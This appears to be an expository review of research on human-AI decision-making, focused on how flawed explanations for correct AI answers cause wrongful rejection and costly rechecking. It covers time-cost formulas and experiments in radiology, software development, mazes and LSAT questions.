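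*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to measure how often radiologists reject an AI in ordinary work. The AI looked for blood clots in the lungs and displayed the image in which it had found one, with a heat map over the suspicious area. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of its flags. Some rejected half and others almost none, and these differences persisted after five years.

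The researchers could not tell which rejections were mistakes, so the rejection rate alone does not show how much accuracy was lost. If 10% of the flags were false, at least two-thirds of the first year's rejections were wrong, but if 30% were false, all of them could have been right. Jakubik and colleagues make the same point with an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person accepts two-thirds of its answers. She could be right every time if she rejects exactly the wrong answers, or only a third of the time if she rejects only correct ones.

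In a pilot study, 121 people each decided on 12 loans with help from an AI that gave correct recommendations for eight. They followed 82% of the correct recommendations and overrode 35% of the incorrect ones. On average, each person rejected about 1.5 correct recommendations and fixed 1.4 mistakes, so their accuracy (66.1%) was almost the same as the AI's (66.7%).

People have many reasons to override an AI that are unrelated to its explanations, so correcting every wrong explanation would not remove them. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, underestimate the AI's accuracy, and prefer advice from humans.

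### Loss of trust in later advice

A wrong explanation may also make people reject later advice. Suppose the person in the first example sees the grey head and becomes warier, so that her hit rate and false alarm rate are both ten points lower for the next 100 recommendations. She loses 2.7 correct answers and gains 0.7, a net loss of two, compared with the one she lost by rejecting the Cerulean Warbler.

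Agarwal and colleagues liken their radiologists' neglect of the AI to "algorithm aversion", which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015. In the 2015 experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make imperfect forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even if they had seen it do better than a human. Those people saw errors in the forecasts themselves, whereas a birder who later learns that the bird really was a Cerulean Warbler has seen the AI name it correctly. She might then trust the AI's names more and its descriptions less.

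If she never finds out that the answer was right, she may count the wrong explanation as a wrong answer. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, 240 have visible flaws but only 100 are incorrect. If she counts all 240 as incorrect and the rest as correct, she will conclude that the AI is right 76% of the time instead of 90%. If she is right 80% of the time herself, she would then wrongly think she is more accurate than the AI.

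Radiologists at the hospital rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first but only 12% by the second year, although they must have seen some false flags by then. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the system was accurate or were checking it less carefully. Among those who rejected the most flags, the rate fell and then rose again. A radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% in the second year and about 50% by the fifth, though it was not necessarily the same people each year.

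## What checking the answer anew costs in time

Fok and Weld claim that the AI saves no time when a wrong explanation forces a person to solve the problem herself. This is true of that one case, and she even loses a little time, because she has also read the AI's advice. But the AI may save enough time on other cases to make up for the loss.

Suppose it takes her *r* minutes to read the advice and *s* minutes to solve a case alone, and she solves a share *f* of the cases afresh. Her average time per case is

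*r* + *fs*

She saves time if this is less than *s*, which means that *r*/*s* has to be below 1 − *f*.

The AI in the earlier example is right 90% of the time, and 240 of its 1,000 recommendations have a visible flaw in the explanation. If she solves those 240 cases herself, *f* is 0.24. Reading the advice takes 2 minutes and solving a case takes 10, so each case she redoes takes 12 minutes, but the average over all cases is 2 + 0.24 × 10 = 4.4 minutes. She finishes the 1,000 cases in about 73 hours, compared with 167 without the AI. The AI makes her slower only if she redoes more than 80% of the cases.

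The table gives the average number of minutes per case when solving one alone takes 10.

| Time to read the advice | 6% redone | 24% redone | 50% redone | All redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 5.6 | 7.4 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 minutes | 8.6 | 10.4 | 13 | 18 |

If an explanation takes almost as long to read as the problem takes to solve, redoing even a quarter of the cases cancels all the time saved. This could easily happen with reasoning models, which write out long working.

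Of the 240 flagged answers, 180 are correct. Redoing those 180 takes her 1,800 minutes, or 1.8 minutes per case when spread over all 1,000. She spends this time because the AI is sometimes right for the wrong reason. If only the 60 incorrect answers had flawed explanations, she would average 2.6 minutes per case instead of 4.4.

She spends more time per case if she sees flaws that are not there. If she mistakes 30% of sound explanations for flawed ones, she will redo about 47% of the cases and average 6.7 minutes per case. She also spends more time if flaws appear mostly on hard problems. If the flagged cases take 20 minutes each to solve while the average over all cases is still 10, she averages 6.8 minutes.

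### When the work has to start again

She does not always need the full ten minutes for a flagged case, because she can sometimes repair the explanation or check the answer without one.

Suppose an AI says that 8,633 is 89 × 97 but gives a nonsensical account of how it found these factors. A person can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Finding the factors without the AI, by trying each prime in turn starting from 2, would take 24 divisions.

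With problems like this, she would do best to ignore the explanations. If a check takes one minute, she can check every answer and solve only the 10% that are wrong, which takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 minutes per problem and catches every wrong answer. If she used the explanations to decide which answers to check, she would miss the 40 wrong answers that have no visible flaw.

Whether such a check exists depends on the question. Suppose the AI is asked whether 8,633 is a prime number, and it correctly answers "no" but explains that the number is 87 × 99. That product is 8,613, so the explanation is wrong, and the answer "no" contains no factors that she could multiply to check it. The same is true of the maze puzzle, where the answer is only "yes, there is a path" and the proof is in the explanation.

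A wrong explanation may be close enough to a right one that the person checking it can repair it. If a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2 but still reports the correct answer, 12, she only has to redo the multiplication with 0.15. A lawyer whose AI correctly says that an appeal is late, but states the 30-day rule too broadly, can look up the rule and apply it to the dates. Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation showing 90% of the path through a maze could still save enough effort to be useful, because the person only has to find the rest.

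Repairs can fail, though, and then she has lost the time she spent on the repair and still has to solve the problem. If an attempt takes *p* minutes and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is

*p* + (1 − *q*)*s*

This is less than *s* only if *p*/*s* is below *q*. Where a sound explanation would prove the answer, *q* cannot be higher than the chance that the answer is correct, because a false answer has no sound proof. When this AI's explanation has a visible flaw, that chance is 75%. If she repairs every explanation whose answer is correct, and each attempt takes 3 minutes, a flagged case takes 5.5 minutes on top of the reading instead of 10. Her average over all cases falls from 4.4 minutes to 3.3.

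Fok and Weld's claim holds in full only when the user can neither check the AI's answer directly nor repair its explanation. A loan officer who spots a false claim about an applicant's employment cannot look up whether the applicant will repay. Removing the false reason doesn't give her a better one, so she has to assess the application herself. Her assessment is a second opinion and can't verify the AI's answer, because repayment depends partly on events nobody can foresee.

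Fok and Weld think that explanations do not allow verification in most of the tasks that researchers study, such as predicting whether an offender will be arrested again or judging whether a review is fake. In those tasks, even a right explanation would not have saved much checking time. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits. The AI picks the exit with the shortest path from the start and draws only that path. Even if the path is legal, it does not show that the paths to the other two exits are longer, so a person who wants to be sure has to search for them anyway. If the drawn path goes through a wall, she therefore loses little extra time. A wrong explanation wastes the most time when a right one would have proved the answer quickly.

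### Rechecking after seeing the answer

Someone who has read the AI's answer can't really start from scratch. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an AI's explanation before forming their own view became anchored, meaning their judgement stayed close to what they had seen first. Anchoring may shorten the recheck, because the person can stop as soon as they find a line of reasoning that leads to the AI's answer, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

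Suppose there are two possible answers, the flagged one is 75% likely to be correct, and she is right 70% of the time when she works independently. If she reaches the same answer as the AI, it is 87.5% likely to be correct. Now suppose that in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, seeing the AI's answer leads her to agree with it. Her agreement then raises the probability from 75% to only about 80%, although she may have spent just as long on the problem.

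She could stay independent by writing down her own answer before she looks at the AI's. But she would spend 10 minutes on every case and 2 more on the advice, so the AI can make her more accurate but can't save her time.

### How people decide whether to check

So far *f* has been a fixed number, but people decide how much to recheck. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the costs against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously. A person can engage with the task, by solving it or checking the AI's answer, or simply rely on the AI. Engaging takes time and effort but avoids some mistakes.

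On this account, an explanation makes people check the AI's answer more only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them was about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's explanation of an answer about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

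Five experiments tested the idea with a total of 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path led people to accept fewer wrong answers on large mazes (50 × 50 squares), but made no detectable difference on small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect on the medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not hard enough. When written directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the highlighting on the medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers, about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after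 it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

The experiment that varied pay is better evidence that people choose how much to check, because the results above could also mean that people miss errors that are hard to see. In the experiment, 114 people solved 50 × 50 mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The mazes were the same size in both halves, so people could evidently check more than they did for 1 cent.

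In the last experiment, participants chose between doing a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and doing one for fewer credits with the answer plus an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how much participants valued an explanation. On 25 × 25 mazes, participants would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. They would give up about 17 more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one.

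Vasconcelos and colleagues never showed participants a correct answer with a wrong explanation. Every correct answer came with a path that crossed no walls, so participants could safely reject any answer whose path crossed one. The researchers also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but not how long people took to check them.

Still, their account suggests what people will do when the AI is right for the wrong reason. Once the explanation has failed, a person can no longer use it to check the answer easily, so she must either accept the answer or spend ten minutes redoing the case. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, redoing the 240 flagged cases would raise her total from 900 correct answers to 912. That would take 2,400 minutes, or 200 minutes for each additional correct answer.

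Accepting the flagged answers makes sense for her unless a correct answer is worth more than three hours of her time. It may well be worth that to a doctor, but probably not to someone who identifies birds for fun. If she is right only 70% of the time, rechecking takes just as long and makes her less accurate than accepting every answer. The AI may therefore save a lot of time in practice because people overlook or ignore the flaws.

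### The cost of reconciling disagreement

Some researchers have tried to design AI that accounts for the effort of dealing with its advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) uses the term "reconciliation costs" for the time and effort that an expert spends on AI advice that contradicts her own judgement. In the paper's settings, the expert decides before seeing the advice, so the AI can improve her decision only by taking up more of her time.

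*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) argues that better accuracy alone does not justify the time spent checking an answer anew. It compares AI advice to having two radiologists read every image. Double reading makes diagnosis more accurate, but it is not common in the United States because of doubts about whether it is worth the expense.

The 2024 paper gives the expected loss when the AI contradicts the expert as

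*pV*(advice) + (1 − *p*)*V*(own answer) + α

Here *p* is the probability that the expert accepts the advice, *V* is the loss from the final decision, and α is the loss from dealing with the contradiction. If a wrong decision adds a loss of 1 and α is 0.05, then 20 contradictions add as much loss as one wrong decision. The system withholds its advice if it estimates that the loss will be lower when the expert keeps her own answer.

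With two possible answers, the formula implies that contradicting her is worthwhile if

*p*(2*q* − 1) > α

where *q* is now the probability that the AI is right when the two disagree. Accepting the advice raises her chance of being right from 1 − *q* to *q*, and she accepts it with probability *p*.

This lets us estimate how much a wrong explanation reduces the value of advice. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right about 56% of the time if its explanation has a visible flaw and about 89% of the time if it doesn't. If she accepts 40% of the AI's advice in both cases, whether or not it is correct, she has to work through an average of about 20 disagreements to prevent one error when the explanation has a visible flaw, and about three when it doesn't.

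Wolczynski and colleagues' formula assigns the same cost α to every contradiction and no cost to advice that agrees with the expert, regardless of the quality of the explanation. But someone who reads a wrong explanation may well recheck her answer even when the AI agrees with it.

TeamRules is a system that gives advice as if-then rules, accounting for how accurate a person is and how likely she is to accept a recommendation. Its developers tested it on real datasets with simulated people. In the 2024 simulations, it added more value than the other advisers they tried and avoided making decisions worse than the person's own. The 2022 version gave up some accuracy to contradict people less often when contradictions were costly. The researchers set this cost, α, themselves, so the simulations show how to handle a given cost but don't measure how large it is for real experts.

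### Checking time in real work

The most detailed measurements come from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

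Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the tasks, they predicted AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge their time this badly may keep reading and rechecking advice long after it has stopped saving them time.

Becker and colleagues also labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If that share is typical, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of that work. Even without those 11 minutes, the task would take longer with AI than without it.

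The 9% is a partial measure of checking time. It includes time spent fixing code and leaves out testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately, although some of that must have been done to check the AI's code. It also combines correct and incorrect code, with no indication of whether the AI gave a wrong reason for either, so we can't tell from it how much time developers spent rechecking code that was already correct.

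A developer can run code without needing an explanation of it, but running it does not show whether it meets all of a project's requirements, many of which nobody has written down. One developer said the AI did not know about an odd backwards-compatibility case that made a specific line necessary. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote.

All the developers also reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself. His attempt fits Fok and Weld's claim, except that the AI's code was apparently not right to begin with.

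The developers in this trial used models from early 2025. METR (2026) reported a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated that AI reduced time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

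METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. This affects the formula too, because *r* should include the time a person spends attending to the advice but not the time they are free to do other work. The second experiment compares total time on a task, so it does not isolate checking time.

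Workers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. If that were accurate, workers would have little time to redo tasks. By the formula, someone who needs a fifth of the usual time to read the AI's output could redo at most 13% of her tasks and still work three times as fast.

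METR gives several reasons to doubt the figure. Participants in its first trial had overestimated the time they saved by about 40 percentage points, and only about 2% of the people it emailed answered the survey. Respondents may also have counted tasks they would never have done without AI. The published results do not show how much of their time went into checking.

Measuring only the developer's time misses some of the checking, because another developer usually reviews the code before it becomes part of the project. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues counted the time developers spent responding to these reviews but not the time the reviewers spent. The AI could therefore save its user time while making a colleague spend more time on review.

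*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for analysing software teams. The data suggest that by May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output.

These figures measure review time, but they do not isolate the time spent checking AI answers. Review time can rise because people submit more code, or because the code contains more errors. If there are more errors, the extra checking is useful, but it addresses AI answers that are wrong rather than ones that are right for the wrong reason. The data also do not come from an experiment, so other changes in these teams may explain part of the increase.

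Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which AI advice made radiologists take longer over a diagnosis without improving it enough to justify the extra time. They attribute much of that extra time to advice that contradicts a radiologist's first judgement. The extra time is a closer measure of rechecking than a developer's total time on a task, but it covers both good and bad advice and does not separate advice with a wrong explanation from advice with a correct one.

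Overworked experts may also stop consulting the AI altogether. Wolczynski and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, citing research by Lebovitz and colleagues on experts who use AI in high-stakes work. In the example, a radiologist who ignores the advice spends no time reading or rechecking it, so she is back to ten minutes per case, but she loses the help of an AI that is right 90% of the time.

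## Ways to reduce wrongful rejection and rechecking

A wrong explanation can lead a birder to reject a correct identification or spend time rechecking it. To prevent this, an app's designers could give her an explanation she can check quickly, show only the species name, correct the explanation before she sees it, or present the evidence for several species without recommending one.

### Explanations that the reader can verify

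Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is information that makes the answer to a hard problem easy to check. In the three-colour problem, for example, each point in a network must be given one of three colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. A network of 30 points and 60 connections has about 206 trillion possible colourings, but if an AI supplies one that works, a person can confirm it by checking each connection.

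The comparison holds for people, although computers solve mazes much more easily than colouring problems. A passage from a trusted source can also make checking easy. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace, the reader needs no other evidence.

Explanations that let a reader confirm an answer reduce both wrongful rejection and rechecking, because the reader then has no reason to reject the answer or solve the problem again. They help less when they are wrong. If maze software draws a path that goes through a wall, for example, the maze may still have another way out. But a program can usually check an explanation that a reader could check mechanically, so the software could test its own path for walls and look for a better one before showing anything.

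When an AI highlights the wrong passage from a trusted source, the reader can also correct the error easily. In Fok and Weld's example, the article says that Einstein's family moved to Munich in 1880. If the AI answered "Ulm" but highlighted the move to Munich, the reader could find the right sentence just above it, so the main risk is that the source is mistaken.

Verification depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos into when one member of a group can show the others that an answer is correct. The group needs a shared system, such as arithmetic, and enough information to solve the problem. Members who cannot solve it must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the member who can solve it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. A beginner at birdwatching may not be able to tell that a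 description of a warbler is correct, and a loan officer never has enough information to prove that an applicant will repay.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments:

| | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allows verification** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Explanation does not allow verification** | 0 | 3 | 21 |

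The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. In the three unclear cases, people who saw explanations did better than both the AI and people working alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

If verification had nothing to do with complementary performance, the 26 clear results would show such a close match between the two only about once in 66,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allow verification, and they did so after the results were published. Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they classed written explanations of multiple-choice questions as verifiable in the two interactive studies but not in a study of questions about long documents.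 The tasks also differ in other ways. A maze has a definite solution, whereas many of the failures came from tasks such as predicting whether an offender would be arrested again.

Later results only partly fit the theory. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten hard questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The students were in four groups of 20, and each group saw ChatGPT-5's answers in a different form.

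| What students saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice replaced with the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with explanations by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the model's explanations, students did better than the AI, which scored 60%. No group worked without AI, so this is not proof of complementary performance. But students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, so it would be surprising if students without any help could reach 72.5%. (Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, which looks like a copying mistake, but the gaps in accuracy are large.)

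In their table, Fok and Weld classify explanations of LSAT questions as not allowing verification. Either they were wrong about these questions, or ChatGPT-5's explanations made the answers easier to verify than older explanations did. The second possibility is plausible because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. But if researchers decide whether an explanation allowed verification only after seeing the result, no result can count against the theory. They could instead rate explanations in advance, for example by timing how long people take to confirm an answer with each one.

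Written explanations may not make people more accurate, even when they could in principle check the answer themselves. Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Everything needed to solve the puzzles is on the screen, yet people who saw written explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer. One possible reason is that people had to translate the explanations back into shapes.

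*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it tells people about the correct answer beyond what they already use. Its reanalysis of earlier experiments finds that explanations reliably improved decisions about deception but offered little new information about whether a text was positive or negative. Fok and Weld think that people can't verify the AI's answer in either task. Explanations can therefore improve decisions even when people can't use them to verify the answer, although people may still be less accurate than the AI.

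### Showing the recommendation alone

If the app shows only "Cerulean Warbler", without an explanation, the birder has less to read, and a faulty explanation about a grey head can't lead her to reject the name. But she also loses the valid explanations that would have persuaded her to accept other correct names.

In the buildings experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people rejected 12.1% of correct answers shown without explanations, 7.5% of those with right explanations and 14.0% of those with wrong ones. If these rates held when right and wrong explanations were mixed, showing explanations would reduce wrongful rejection unless more than about 71% of correct answers had wrong explanations. The true threshold could be very different, because the estimates are imprecise and a few wrong explanations might make people distrust the right ones.

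In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was correct for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of its correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). People rejected 40.0% of its incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

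Accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation. Mishra and colleagues warn that people may have improved simply by agreeing with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. The improvement therefore does not show that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

Explanations can lead people to accept more AI recommendations without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes and school results with help from GPT-4o. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave none, but they were no more accurate. Their acceptance of incorrect predictions seemed to rise at least as much as their acceptance of correct ones.

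The LSAT experiment is the exception, since the model's explanations helped students both follow correct advice and recover from wrong advice. It is also much smaller, with 20 people per group. A likely reason is that students could check an explanation against the question's text, while a car buyer cannot confirm a fair price from the listing.

None of these three teams graded the explanations, so their results combine the benefit of right explanations with any harm from wrong ones. Removing all explanations seems a poor way to reduce wrongful rejection. It makes more sense when an AI's explanations are nearly always bad, or when people accept too much incorrect advice.

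Removing explanations would save time, though. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They spent about four times as long on the final decision when the suggestion came with a written explanation as when it came with none.

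People also seem to skip explanations when they already agree with the answer. In the explanation for one easy case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those shown it did not comply. Everyone had already chosen the right answer, which the AI also recommended. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI's recommendation matched their first answer as when it differed.

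An app could hide the explanation unless the person disagrees with the AI or asks to see it. This would save reading time and keep a wrong explanation from leading her to abandon a correct answer that she and the AI share. But a wrong explanation would still appear when they disagree, which is when it is most likely to stop her from adopting the AI's correct answer. She would also have to give her own answer first, which takes time.

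These experiments do not separate rejecting advice from rechecking it. A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* shows a useful way to do so. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research. If they chose research, they could say they did so because the AI was wrong or because they needed more information.

### Checking the explanation first

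Designers can also try to detect wrong explanations before anyone reads them. The system could then correct them, hide them, or mark the faulty steps.

For arithmetic and algebra, an ordinary program can do some of this checking. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks that run while a model is reasoning, take little compute, and don't need a second language model. Such a check could catch the model that multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. Ideally, the model would then correct 0.2 to 0.15. But it might keep 0.2 and change the answer to 16, replacing a correct answer that had a bad reason with an incorrect one.

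In the experiments, when a program found an error in a wrong answer and the model received a correction, the answer became correct only 21% to 51% of the time. The checks can also reject valid steps. For example, a check might reject *x*² = *x* because it is false for most numbers, even in a problem where *x* can only be 0 or 1.

Checking each statement in an explanation separately can miss that the statements together do not support the answer. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the correct conclusion of a deduction puzzle, and individual steps seemed correct, but together they did not support the conclusion. The paper proposes translating the reasoning into formal logic and using a theorem prover, a program that checks whether one statement follows from others. This method suits deduction puzzles better than diagnoses or descriptions of birds, which depend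 on facts about the world.

For those, a system needs a human expert or another language model to judge the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models find errors, including missing premises, which both people and models found hardest to spot. The models caught 31% of the missing premises with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. Both prompts wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. A prompt aimed at missing premises caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

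Researchers can test a checker by inserting errors themselves, so that they know where the errors are. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tests VERA this way. VERA is a system that audits how language models reason about security flaws in software. It judges the reasoning separately from the verdict, so it can flag a correct verdict with a bad justification. A checker that catches inserted errors could still miss natural ones, which may be subtler.

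### Can a model recognise a bad reason for a right answer?

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation. Each model then judged whether its own response contained a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

On average, the models answered "yes" about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o always did, but GPT-5 did so only about 48% of the time. In a similar test, where the models had to leave out part of the justification, they recognised the gap about 46% of the time. (Mancoridis and Hitzig report these as scores adjusted for guessing: 0.58, 1.00, −0.05 and −0.08.)

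These scores measure a model's agreement with itself more than its ability to detect errors. "Yes" was always the expected answer, so a model that answers "yes" to everything would score perfectly. GPT-5 may have done badly because the explanation it wrote to be wrong was actually sound, and it correctly judged it so. The question also named the kind of fault to look for, which a checker would not normally know.

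Self-agreement may not be a good sign. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier AI conversations. A model that approves its own explanation may be repeating the error that produced it.

### What to do with a flagged explanation

How much a checker helps depends on what the interface does with its findings. The AI in the earlier example is right 90% of the time and gives 240 visibly flawed explanations in every 1,000, of which 180 accompany correct answers. A checker that catches 79% of flawed explanations and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones will flag about 190 flawed explanations and 152 sound ones.

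Suppose the reader notices every flaw on the screen, redoes any case with a visible flaw or a warning, and accepts the other answers. As before, reading takes 2 minutes and redoing a case takes 10.

| What happens to flagged explanations | Cases redone | Minutes per case | Accuracy if she is right 70% of the time alone | Accuracy if she is right 80% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 240 | 4.4 | 88.8% | 91.2% |
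| The system hides them | 50 | 2.5 | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| The system adds a warning | 392 | 5.9 | 85.0% | 89.0% |

Hiding the flaws in the AI's reasoning saves nearly two minutes per case. The less accurate reader becomes slightly more accurate because she replaces fewer correct answers with worse ones of her own. The more accurate reader loses about a point of accuracy because some of the hidden flaws were useful signs that an answer was wrong.

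Warnings make both readers slower and less accurate, because they redo 152 cases whose explanations were sound. A warning would be more useful to a reader who misses many flaws on her own. It would also do less harm if she treated it as a reason to reread the explanation rather than as proof that the answer is wrong.

Marking the exact step in an AI's explanation that seems wrong would let a reviewer check that step without redoing the whole case. She may then be able to dismiss a mistaken mark quickly, or repair the explanation if the mark is right.

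A clearer layout can help people find a wrong step even when it isn't marked. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time when an interactive graph displayed the reasoning, compared with 66.1% when they read ordinary text. The interactive versions did not make them significantly faster. After finding the step, people still need to know whether the answer depends on it, because the answer may be right anyway.

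Another approach is to highlight the facts in the question that each part of the reasoning uses. *HoT* (2025) tested this with 63 students who checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions. With highlights, they spent about 47 seconds on each answer, nearly 25% less time than without them. However, *HoT* cites earlier research by Ramírez and colleagues in which low-quality highlights made people less accurate.

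### Confidence in the answer and in the explanation

A person who finds a flaw in an AI's explanation needs to know how likely the answer is to be correct anyway. She can't learn this from a single confidence score for the whole response if the answer is probably right but the explanation is probably wrong.

The app could instead tell the birder that the description may be mistaken but that its names have been right in 75% of similar cases. She could then compare that figure with her own accuracy when deciding whether to keep the name, which could reduce both wrongful rejection and unnecessary rechecking. The developer would have to measure this figure from past cases in which someone had graded both the name and the description, and measure it again whenever the model changed.

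Cohen and colleagues tested showing people the AI's confidence in its answer, but not a separate confidence in its explanation. On the LSAT questions, students who saw a probability for each option were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the answer (47.0% versus 48.5%). The probabilities were a poor guide because ChatGPT-5 had often given very high ones to wrong answers.

Probabilities looked more useful for the visual puzzles, where they came from a different model. People who saw them followed 75.8% of the model's correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.5%, the highest among the groups with AI, but not significantly higher than the others.

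Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the system had overruled these people whenever its preferred answer was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, and the rejection of correct advice would have fallen from 24.2% to 5.0%. Recovery from incorrect advice would also have fallen, to 31.2%. Nobody used this procedure, and it would take the final decision away from the person when the model is confident. A milder version would leave the decision with the person and tell them when the model is confident enough that they need not check.

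### Evidence for several options

In an approach researchers call evaluative AI, the AI sets out the evidence for and against several possible answers and leaves the choice to the person, instead of recommending one. The birder might see three candidate species, each with a list of features that match the photograph or conflict with it. If the list for the Cerulean Warbler wrongly includes a grey head, she can cross out that feature and still compare the rest.

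This keeps her from judging the whole answer by its one explanation. She also has no recommendation to reject, much as in the tie-breaker procedure, where people never see the AI's answer. But she can still choose the wrong bird, and she doesn't learn which name the AI rates most likely. That is a large loss if she is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time.

Showing people evidence for several options may slow them down, since it takes longer to read than one explanation. Fok and Weld point out that methods which force people to think harder can improve accuracy but also take more time and effort and leave people less satisfied.

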